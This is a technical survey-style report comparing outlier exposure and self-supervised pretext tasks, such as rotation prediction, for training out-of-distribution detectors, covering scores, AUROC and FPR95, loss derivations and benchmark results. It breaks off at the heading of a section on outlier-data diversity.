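# Training out-of-distribution detectors: outlier exposure and self-supervised pretext tasks compared

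## What out-of-distribution detection is and what the two training signals add

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the distribution the model is meant to handle. It matters most for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if it belongs to none of them. Some methods detect OOD inputs from the output of a trained classifier without changing it. Others change the training, and this report compares two of them. Outlier exposure (OE) trains the detector on a second dataset, from outside the distribution, as examples of OOD inputs. Self-supervised pretext tasks use only in-distribution data and train the network to predict labels that can be generated automatically, such as how far a program has rotated an image.

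Suppose a classifier can tell cats, dogs and horses apart, and someone gives it a photograph of a car. The network computes one number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities for the three animals add up to one, so the classifier has to divide them among horse, dog and cat even when the image shows a car. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead in the logits can become a probability close to one. If the logits for horse, dog and cat are 3, 2 and 1, horse gets 67%; if the horse logit is 5, it gets 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits gave its top class an average probability of 91% on random noise.

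Ordinary training does not prevent a network from confidently labelling inputs that belong to none of its classes. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features distinguish them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an airplane with some of those features can get a confident label although it looks like neither animal. Similarly, a car can be confidently labelled "horse" if the network has learned to associate a long body with that class.

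A system's response to a flagged input depends on its job. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which gave outlier exposure its name, mentions handing the input to a person or continuing under a more conservative fallback policy. A diagnostic system might send an odd scan to a radiologist, and a robot might stop. Both responses have drawbacks, so a detector that flags too many inputs is also a bad detector.

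### Scores, thresholds and the softmax baseline

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution the detector must treat as familiar, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from outside it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, defines this formally. A second distribution is OOD relative to a first if, for any share δ below 1, some region of inputs and labels holds more than δ of the second distribution's probability and an arbitrarily small share of the first's. The paper's example is a car image compared with a dataset of animals. Image classifiers use a simpler working rule, under which an image is OOD when its true class is not one of the classifier's classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for an animal classifier with a dog class.

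Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the familiar data, while far-OOD inputs differ clearly in content and appearance. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles or apples, as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. The line is harder to draw for ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They sorted the OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K by how badly existing detectors did on them, so the near-OOD label there partly reflects difficulty for those detectors.

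A detector computes an OOD score for each input, higher when the input looks less familiar, and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. The standard baseline score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel and needs no extra training. It is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's highest class probability, and a low value counts as the sign of an OOD input. (Turned into an OOD score, it takes a minus sign.)

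A detector can still use the MSP despite the digit classifier's 91% confidence on random noise, because it only needs to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. The classifier gave a randomly chosen digit a higher MSP than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of scenes, the top probability on the scenes averaged 72%, and the ranking was right for 95% of pairs. Comparing MSP values is therefore quite informative, even though a single value is a poor guide to how far to trust a prediction.

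Still, MSP measures how unsure the classifier is about which familiar class an input belongs to, not about whether it belongs to any. A photograph of a cat and a dog can get a low MSP even though both classes are familiar. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label. When one of these ID images was paired with an OOD image, MSP-type scores told them apart only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

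### Labelled classes or a single class

MSP needs a classifier with at least two classes, and not every detector has one. In the labelled multi-class setting, the detector is also a classifier, trained on several familiar classes. In the one-class setting, all the familiar data form a single class without labels, and everything else is OOD. Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, give the example of a network that must learn from a collection of dog pictures to recognise non-dogs. A softmax over one class always returns 100%, so MSP cannot distinguish dogs from non-dogs. Training a classifier directly also fails because the network can assign every input to the one class, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

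Researchers also test the two settings differently. In the labelled setting, they usually train on one whole dataset and take the OOD inputs from others, which may differ in subject, style and image quality at once. In the one-class setting, they usually train a separate detector on each class of a dataset and test it with the remaining classes as outliers. All the images then come from the same source, and the outliers are similar to the familiar class.

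Results from one setting therefore do not carry over to the other, and which training signal works better can depend on the setting. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) found that a pretext-task detector outperformed outlier exposure on one-class CIFAR-10. In Zhang and colleagues' labelled CIFAR-10 test, however, outlier exposure did better than rotation prediction on near-OOD inputs.

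### How to read AUROC and FPR95

The percentages of correctly ranked pairs above are AUROC values. AUROC, the most common measure, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve stands for one threshold and shows what share of the positives the detector catches there and what share of the negatives it wrongly flags. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input.

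For example, three ID inputs with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 form six pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The OOD input at 0.9 scores higher than all three ID inputs, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than all but the ID input at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

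AUROC is convenient for researchers because it needs no threshold, but people who use a detector have to choose one and need to know how it performs there. FPR95 measures the share of negatives that the detector wrongly flags as positive when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the positives, so lower is better. However, papers disagree about which inputs count as positives.

In the outlier exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives, as do Zhang and colleagues. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count ID images as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

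For the five scores from before, the same detector and data give different error rates depending on which group counts as positive. With so few inputs, 95% of a group means all of it. To catch both OOD inputs, the threshold has to drop to 0.5, which also flags the ID input at 0.6, so one of the three ID inputs (33%) is a false alarm. To accept all three ID inputs, the threshold has to be just above 0.6, which misses the OOD input at 0.5, one of two (50%). AUROC does not have this problem, since swapping the positives and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

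Papers from 2026 still differ on which data they use to set the threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, uses the anomalous inputs, whereas *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), an image benchmark, use the ID data. The ID-based version is closer to what a builder can do, because builders have familiar data for setting a threshold but usually lack real outliers. The OOD-based version measures the false-alarm rate at a required catch rate. When outliers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber catches. With 10 OOD inputs among 10,000, an FPR95 of 10% means nine or ten catches and about 1,000 false alarms.

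A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high FPR95. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images for out-of-distribution detection research, includes comparisons in which AUROC values above 90% come with high false positive rates. Outliers that are easy for people to spot can also be hard for detectors. In the same paper, one established detector had an FPR95 of 90.6% on wood pellets, which people can clearly distinguish from the familiar classes.

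Small test sets also add noise. For an FPR95 of p measured on n OOD images with a fixed threshold, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. With the 655 images of *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the 95% margin of error is up to 3.9 points either way, so a lead of one or two points there could be due to chance.

### What each signal supplies

Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues found that the MSP baseline and similar scores let through more than 60% of OOD inputs on average, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. To test whether a better score would help, they trained an "oracle" for four of these classifiers. The oracle was a linear classifier with access to the networks' internal features for both ID and OOD images, which no real detector would have. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Some of the information was missing from the features, and no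 score can recover it afterwards, which is the reason to change the training.

Outlier exposure trains the network on an auxiliary outlier dataset alongside the familiar data. In the usual version, the loss pushes the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on those outliers. MSP then works as before, but with a wider gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that outliers that fully represent what a detector will meet in use are hard to find, so practitioners use a large and diverse dataset instead, such as the web-text collection C4 for language. Even so, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), no finite training can ensure detection of every possible OOD input unless one restricts what those inputs may be. Outlier exposure therefore relies on what the network learns from one set of outliers carrying over to others,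 and Li and colleagues doubt that it generally does. A fair test of this needs training outliers that share no classes with the test outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, the two sets did share classes, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

A pretext task needs no outliers, because its labels come from the familiar data. In rotation prediction, a program turns each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network learns to predict which rotation was applied. Texture alone doesn't show whether a zebra is upside down, so the network has to learn something about shape. At test time the program turns the new image in the same four ways, and the OOD score rises when the network gives the true rotations low probability. This method also relies on an assumption, that the network will predict rotations less well on unfamiliar inputs, but a network that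 learned which way up a horse goes may do just as well with a car. The task must also be solvable on the familiar data. Golan and El-Yaniv, who used 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations, showed that telling a digit from its mirror image is a poor task when the familiar digit is an 8.

The requirements follow from these designs. The training figures for outlier exposure come from the original CIFAR experiments, where an epoch is one pass through the familiar training data.

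| | Outlier exposure | Rotation and similar pretext tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data | A large, diverse outlier set that shares no classes with the test outliers | None |
| Labels | None for the outliers; class labels for the familiar data only if the detector is also a classifier | None by hand; class labels only if the detector is also a classifier |
| Known symmetries of the data | Not needed | Needed, since each transformation must visibly change familiar inputs |
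| Training cost | 10 epochs of fine-tuning after 100 of ordinary training | Altered copies of every image: 4 for rotation, 72 for Golan and El-Yaniv's set |
| Cost at test time | One pass through the network | One pass per altered copy, so 4 or 72 |

Training on 72 copies of each image doesn't have to take 72 times as long. Golan and El-Yaniv cut the number of epochs from 200 to three, which kept the number of network updates about the same. The extra computation at test time is harder to avoid, because their score adds up the network's outputs over all 72 copies of each new image.

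## Training a detector on an auxiliary outlier dataset

Outlier exposure usually starts from a trained classifier. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned all of a convolutional network already trained on the familiar images, using those images and outliers together for ten epochs and starting at a hundredth of the original learning rate. For text, they trained a small recurrent network for five epochs and fine-tuned it for two. The architecture and the MSP score stay the same.

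### The loss and its effect on one outlier

Each fine-tuning step uses a batch of labelled familiar inputs and a batch of unlabelled outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, followed the same image schedule with 128 familiar images and 256 outliers per step. The network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big]$$

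where f_k(x) is the probability the network gives to class k, y is the correct class and K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the network's output, which is lowest when every class gets probability 1/K. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

Choosing λ requires some outliers, and tuning it on the test outliers would give the method information that a real detector lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues instead made validation outliers from noise, averages of two photographs, and photographs cut into 16 tiles that were then shuffled. They also chose λ so that classification accuracy hardly changed.

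Suppose the animal classifier from before sees a car during fine-tuning and outputs 0.7 for horse, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for cat. The outlier term for this image is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.7 + \ln 0.2 + \ln 0.1) = 1.42$$

and the lowest possible value, with one third for each class, is ln 3 = 1.10. The derivative of this term with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1/K, which gives 0.37 for horse, −0.13 for dog and −0.23 for cat. Gradient descent moves each logit the opposite way, so the horse logit falls and the other two rise. A single step of size 1 on the logits would cut the horse probability from 0.70 to 0.58. Real steps are much smaller and change the network's weights, which all images share.

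The derivative is largest for outliers that the network labels confidently and zero for those whose probabilities are already equal. The first term still falls as the network assigns a higher horse probability to actual horses. To lower both terms, the network needs features that separate horses from cars as well as from dogs and cats.

### What the loss makes the network estimate

Where familiar inputs and outliers overlap, the two terms pull the output in different directions. To find the balance, take a single input x. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the familiar data and the outliers at x, and let p(k|x) be the probability that a familiar input at x belongs to class k. The part of the expected loss that depends on the output at x is

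$$-\sum_{k}\Big[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k|x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big]\log f_k(x)$$

The outputs must add up to one. Under that constraint, a sum of this form is lowest when each output is proportional to its bracket (a Lagrange multiplier shows that the ratio of bracket to output must be the same for every class). The brackets add up to p_in(x) + λp_out(x), so the best possible output is

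$$f_k^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k|x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the same result and express it as a weighted average of the correct class probabilities and the uniform distribution. The weight on the class probabilities is p_in/(p_in + λp_out), which is the probability that x is in-distribution if outliers occur λ times as often as in-distribution inputs.

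With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and no uncertainty about the label, the top probability is 1 where there are only familiar inputs. It falls to 0.70 where familiar inputs and outliers are equally dense, to 0.26 where outliers are nine times as dense, and to 0.10 where there are only outliers. The MSP therefore tracks a density ratio, which is much better suited to detection than uncertainty about the label. Raising λ to 1 would lower the 0.70 to 0.55. For inputs whose labels are certain, this shifts the threshold without changing the ranking.

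Where neither dataset has any examples, both densities are zero, so the loss does not constrain the network's output. Detection there depends on how the network generalises from its training inputs. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) defines the detection risk on real OOD data, but training can only minimise it on the auxiliary data. According to *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023), a model trained this way may still be overconfident on OOD inputs that differ from its training outliers.

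How well a network generalises depends on the features it has learned, and Cheng, Jiang and Li (2025), in *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for changes that different training methods have in common. They measured interactions, meaning effects on the output that appear only when several parts of the image are present together. For two image patches, with all others masked, the interaction is

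$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where v is the log-odds of the predicted class. If these four outputs are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, the patches add 1.5 together beyond what they add separately. The number of parts involved is the order of the interaction.

Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained by four detection methods: one that trains on worst-case variations of auxiliary outliers, a contrastive pretext method, and two that normalise the network's logits or features. Networks trained by all four methods put more weight on interactions involving more than three quarters of an image's parts, and less on those involving under a quarter. They suggest that this helps because small patterns occur in familiar and unfamiliar images alike, whereas large combinations are more specific. They tested this by training networks with a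 loss that favours interactions of a chosen complexity, and concluded that complex interactions matter most for detection. They also found that near-OOD images produce interactions more like those of familiar images than far-OOD images do. Outlier exposure may have the same effect, but they tested only a later variant of it, not the original loss.

### The 2018 results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets and three text datasets, each with several kinds of unseen outliers. The image datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs), Places365 (365 types of scene) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The text tasks were sorting newsgroup posts by topic, sorting questions by type (TREC) and telling positive from negative film reviews (SST). Fine-tuning used web photographs as outliers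 for the image tasks and Wikipedia sentences for the text tasks.

| Familiar data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with outlier exposure | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |
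| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

False alarms are familiar inputs flagged as OOD, at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers for images and 90% for text.

These gains are large, and they hold even for noise and computer-drawn shapes that look nothing like the web photographs used in training. But including these artificial images in the averages somewhat overstates the improvement. For CIFAR-100, three of the eight test sets are artificial. On the five photographic sets alone, the average AUROC rises from 73.1% to 83.5%, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 15 across all eight.

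The hardest cases barely improved. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. For the Places365 classifier, tested on scenes from 69 unseen categories, AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. Some near-OOD gains were larger. When the two CIFAR datasets were swapped, AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%.

In one of the text comparisons, the outliers for the film-review classifier included other film reviews, from IMDB, and AUROC on them rose from 54.3% to 85.9%. IMDB reviews are also positive or negative, so under the working rule for classifiers they are familiar inputs rather than unknown classes. The detector had learned to recognise a different source of text, which may or may not be what its builder wants.

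After fine-tuning with outliers, the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the softmax output is a better score than the MSP. The loss pushes all of an outlier's probabilities towards 1/K, but the MSP uses only the largest. For example, outputs of (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) have the same MSP, but their cross-entropies are 1.16 and 2.00, and the first looks more like an outlier. Using this score instead of the MSP raised AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5% on Tiny ImageNet, and from 97.8% to 97.9% on CIFAR-10. The change adds negligible computation at test time and helps most when there are many classes.

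### The effect on classification accuracy

In the 2018 experiments, fine-tuning with outliers raised the classification error on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the beginning gave a lower classification error (4.26%) and a lower false-alarm rate (6.2%, compared with 9.5% after fine-tuning). Hendrycks and colleagues still fine-tuned in most experiments because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory.

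In later measurements, outlier exposure lowers accuracy slightly more often than it raises it. In *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), it lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10, from 77.3% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. Some variants reduced accuracy much more. One that transforms the outliers to make them harder brought ImageNet-200 accuracy down to 79.9%.

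Outlier exposure also improves the classifier's calibration when some inputs are OOD. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks trained with and without outlier exposure on equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, counting every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. They first rescaled each network's logits to get the best calibration on familiar data. On CIFAR-10, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.4 percentage points without outlier exposure and 9.3 with it.

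### Reject classes, binary classifiers and energy

Training a network to give outliers equal class probabilities makes them hard to distinguish from familiar inputs that deserve equal probabilities too. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of a one-euro coin from a photograph. Half of the photographs show the side that is the same in every country, so the correct output for them is 1/K for each of the K countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, their target is also 1/K. The network gives both the same output, so no score computed from that output can separate these coins from the chips. Outlier exposure therefore still partly confuses an uncertain label with an unfamiliar input, and Li and colleagues list it among the remedies that do not fix this problem.

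A reject class solves the coin problem. The network gets one extra output, which is the training label for all outliers. The network then assigns poker chips to the reject class and spreads the probability for ambiguous sides of coins over the countries. The detector can use either the reject probability or the highest probability among the familiar classes as its score. At the optimum, the second score equals the probability that the input is familiar times the highest class probability given that it is familiar. This is 1/K for an ambiguous side of a coin and zero for a poker chip.

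A binary classifier ignores the classes and learns only the probability that an input is familiar. It needs no class labels, so it also works in the one-class setting. When some labels exist, it can be trained jointly with the ordinary classifier, as an extra output of the same network. Unlabelled familiar data then helps to train the extra output. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this joint training worked better than outlier exposure when only 10% of the familiar images had labels.

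The energy method uses information that softmax throws away. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

The energy of an input is the negative log of the sum of its exponentiated logits. For logits of 3, 2 and 1, it is −3.41. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy to −13.41 but leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Fine-tuning pushes the energy below one margin on familiar inputs and above another on outliers. In principle it can do this without changing any class probability, so energy is a suitable score when the classifier's predictions should stay the same.

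Bitterwolf and colleagues show that several of these losses have the same ideal solution. Two scores produce the same AUROC on any data if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. By this test, the reject probability (with its sign reversed), the binary classifier and the energy method are equivalent at their optimum, since each ranks inputs by the density ratio p_in/p_out. Outlier exposure and the highest familiar-class probability combine that ratio with the classifier's certainty about the label. The plain ratio would be the best possible score if the test outliers followed the same distribution as the training outliers. They normally don't, and the label information can offer some protection against this mismatch.

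To compare the methods fairly, Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same architecture throughout, with OpenImages photographs as training outliers. They also used the same training schedule for every model except the energy model, which they fine-tuned from the ordinary classifier. In the table and the rest of this section, FPR95 is the ID-based version, the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. "Average" covers all the unseen test sets, and "near" is the other CIFAR dataset.

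| Training and score | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Average FPR95 | Near FPR95 | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Average FPR95 | Near FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 95.2% | 53.0% | 60.4% | 77.2% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 95.1% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Reject class, reject probability | 95.2% | 18.8% | 72.0% | 77.6% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Reject class, top familiar class | 95.2% | 16.5% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 33.3% | 84.5% |
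| Joint binary classifier alone | 95.3% | 19.6% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 31.9% | 95.3% |
| Joint binary classifier times top class | 95.3% | 16.0% | 58.8% | 77.4% | 33.0% | 82.7% |
| Energy | 94.1% | 18.6% | 65.6% | 73.5% | 35.9% | 92.8% |

On average, the outlier-trained methods perform similarly, and all do much better than the ordinary classifier. In the 2018 paper, by contrast, a reject class did worse than outlier exposure. The methods differ more in the near-OOD columns, where scores that rely only on the density ratio accept more OOD images than the ordinary classifier does, and scores that include the label information do better.

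On CIFAR-100, every method trained with outliers did worse on near-OOD images than the classifier trained without any. Outlier exposure accepted only 1.3% of unseen OpenImages photographs but 84.6% of CIFAR-10 images. The network may have learned traits that distinguish OpenImages from both CIFAR datasets, which would not help it tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

The energy method lost 3.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, although its ideal solution would lose none. Bitterwolf and colleagues find no method clearly best overall. When the situation is unknown, they recommend a reject class or a joint binary classifier, scored by the product of familiarity and the top class probability. That choice also works for the euro coins.

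### Losses for one class and for density models

With a single familiar class, the uniform target and the MSP are both useless. The binary classifier is the simplest replacement, but its final layer divides the feature space with a flat boundary, so everything on the familiar side counts as familiar, however far it is from any training example. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypersphere classifier, which instead encloses the familiar data in a ball.

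The loss follows from the ordinary binary one. Let φ(x) be the feature vector the network computes for x, and let y be 1 for familiar inputs and 0 for outliers. A binary classifier minimises the average of −y log ℓ − (1 − y) log(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the predicted probability of being familiar. Setting ℓ = exp(−‖φ(x)‖²), so that the probability falls with distance from the origin, gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\|\phi(x_i)\|^2 - (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\exp(-\|\phi(x_i)\|^2)\big)$$

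The OOD score is the squared distance ‖φ(x)‖². A familiar input at squared distance 0.1 has a loss of 0.1. An outlier at the same distance has a loss of 2.35, and one at squared distance 4 has a loss of only 0.02. Training therefore moves familiar inputs toward the origin and outliers away from it, though moving an outlier beyond a moderate distance reduces the loss very little.

Without outliers, the second part of the loss disappears, leaving the loss of Deep SVDD, an older one-class method, with its centre at the origin. A network could then reach zero loss by mapping every input to the origin. A single outlier rules this out, since the loss for an outlier at the origin is infinite. In experiments by Liznerski and colleagues, the hypersphere classifier beat the plain binary classifier when there were fewer than 32 training outliers or when the outliers were uninformative. With plenty of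 suitable outliers, the plain classifier was enough.

Density models need another loss again, because they output the likelihood of an input and have no class probabilities to flatten. One would expect unfamiliar inputs to get low likelihoods, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that PixelCNN++, an image model trained on CIFAR-10, considered house numbers more likely than CIFAR-10 images. As a detector of house numbers it had an AUROC of 15.8%, far worse than guessing. They fine-tuned it for two epochs with a ranking loss on pairs of one familiar image and one outlier:

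$$\max\{0,\; N + \text{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely images, and N is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier's nll is at least N higher than the familiar image's. AUROC on house numbers rose to 75.8%, and the average over eight test sets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues offer a reason why density alone detects outliers so poorly. Ranking inputs by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal binary classifier trained to separate in-distribution data from uniform noise. There is little reason to expect a classifier trained only to reject noise to reject a photograph of an unfamiliar object.

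Language models can use the same uniform target for the next token instead of the class. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a word-level model of news text this way, and its average AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2%. Classifiers that can assign several labels to one image give each class an independent probability, and the loss lowers all of these probabilities on outliers. On CIFAR-10, this loss raised AUROC from 88.8% to 97.1%.

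### Softer labels and learned subspaces

Two proposals from 2026 change what the network learns from the same kind of outliers. Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target because it treats all familiar classes as equally wrong. An outlier such as a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but a uniform label penalises the network for giving "truck" a higher probability than "cat". They argue that this "over-softening" narrows the gap between familiar inputs and outliers.

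AOE replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature T above 1 and applies softmax, which evens out the probabilities while keeping their order. For the car with outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 gives a target of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The derivative for the horse logit is then 0.18, compared with 0.37 for the uniform target. AOE learns T during training. One loss term moves the softened copy towards the uniform distribution, and another moves the prediction towards the softened copy. For any T above 1, the prediction matches its softened copy only when all probabilities are equal, so AOE still pulls predictions on outliers towards uniformity, but more gently than the uniform target does.

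Wan and colleagues compared the methods using ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. The table gives FPR95 for the version that learns T and the network together.

| Familiar data | Near-OOD: MSP | Outlier exposure | AOE | Far-OOD: MSP | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
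| ImageNet-200 | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Most of the gains are about two points. The largest, 8.7 points on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, shrinks to 1.3 points when a WideResNet replaces ResNet-18. Part of the 8.7-point gain may also have little to do with resemblance between classes, since random soft labels alone lowered the rate from 54.8% to 50.2%. But on CIFAR-10, random soft labels did slightly worse than uniform ones on far-OOD inputs, so the extra information in AOE's labels does seem to help. Wan and colleagues expect little benefit when the outliers resemble none of the familiar classes, because the softened labels then become nearly uniform.

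The table also shows that neither method helps much on ImageNet-200. Outlier exposure lowered FPR95 by about two points on near-OOD inputs and hardly at all on far-OOD inputs, where its AUROC was below the ordinary classifier's (88.2% compared with 90.1%).

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) moves the outlier loss from the class probabilities to the features in the layer before them. Its method, RecOE, learns two low-dimensional subspaces of the feature space, one fitted to familiar inputs and one to outliers. RecOE rescales each feature vector to length 1. For each subspace, it then subtracts the average of the corresponding group and projects the result onto that subspace. The reconstruction error is the squared length of the part the projection leaves out.

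In a two-dimensional example without centring, the familiar subspace is the horizontal axis and the outlier subspace is the vertical axis. The vector (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.36 for the familiar subspace and 0.64 for the outlier subspace. The score is the outlier error minus the familiar error, here 0.28, and a higher score means a more familiar input. During training, one loss term reduces each group's error in its own subspace, another keeps its error in the opposite subspace above a margin, and a third discourages overlap between the two subspaces. These terms and the usual classification loss train the network and the subspaces together.

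The gains over outlier exposure are much larger than AOE's. FPR95 fell from 13.8% to 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.9% to 36.3% on ImageNet-1K, where AUROC rose from 81.6% to 91.1%. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of outlier exposure on both datasets, and each CIFAR-10 epoch took 18% longer. Training only the subspaces, with the rest of the network frozen, still reduced FPR95 on ImageNet-1K to 46.8% and took about a tenth of the time.

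The second subspace contributes less than the design suggests. Adding it to the familiar subspace lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-1K only from 38.2% to 36.3%. On far-OOD images, a recent method that measures distances in feature space and uses no training outliers did slightly better than RecOE, with an FPR95 of 27.9% against 31.5%. RecOE's clearest advantage was on near-OOD images, where its FPR95 was 41.2%, compared with 63.3% for the best competitor.

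In a harder test, Shen and colleagues took both the familiar data (100 classes) and the training outliers (800 classes) from ImageNet-1K. RecOE did better than outlier exposure on FPR95 (63.6% compared with 69.2%, where lower is better) but worse on AUROC (80.8% compared with 85.8%). The better method in this setting depends on the threshold a builder needs.

An experiment by Li and colleagues gives a reason to expect such dependence on the data. When they selected the feature directions of a fixed ImageNet classifier that best revealed one set of OOD images, detection improved on that set but got worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. RecOE retrains the network along with its subspaces, so the result does not directly apply to it. But a subspace fitted to one collection of outliers can still only describe the directions in which those outliers differ.

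## Choosing the outlier data

The choice of training outliers can matter more than the choice of loss. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DOS*, trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with the usual outlier exposure loss on two different outlier sets. With 300,000 small web photographs as outliers, the detector accepted 47.1% of unseen OOD images on average. With a shrunken copy of ImageNet, it accepted 10.0%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the outliers fixed and changed the loss and the score, the averages for CIFAR-100 only ranged from 31.1% to 35.9%. (All of these are ID-based FPR95 values, as are those below unless the text says otherwise.)

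### Diversity

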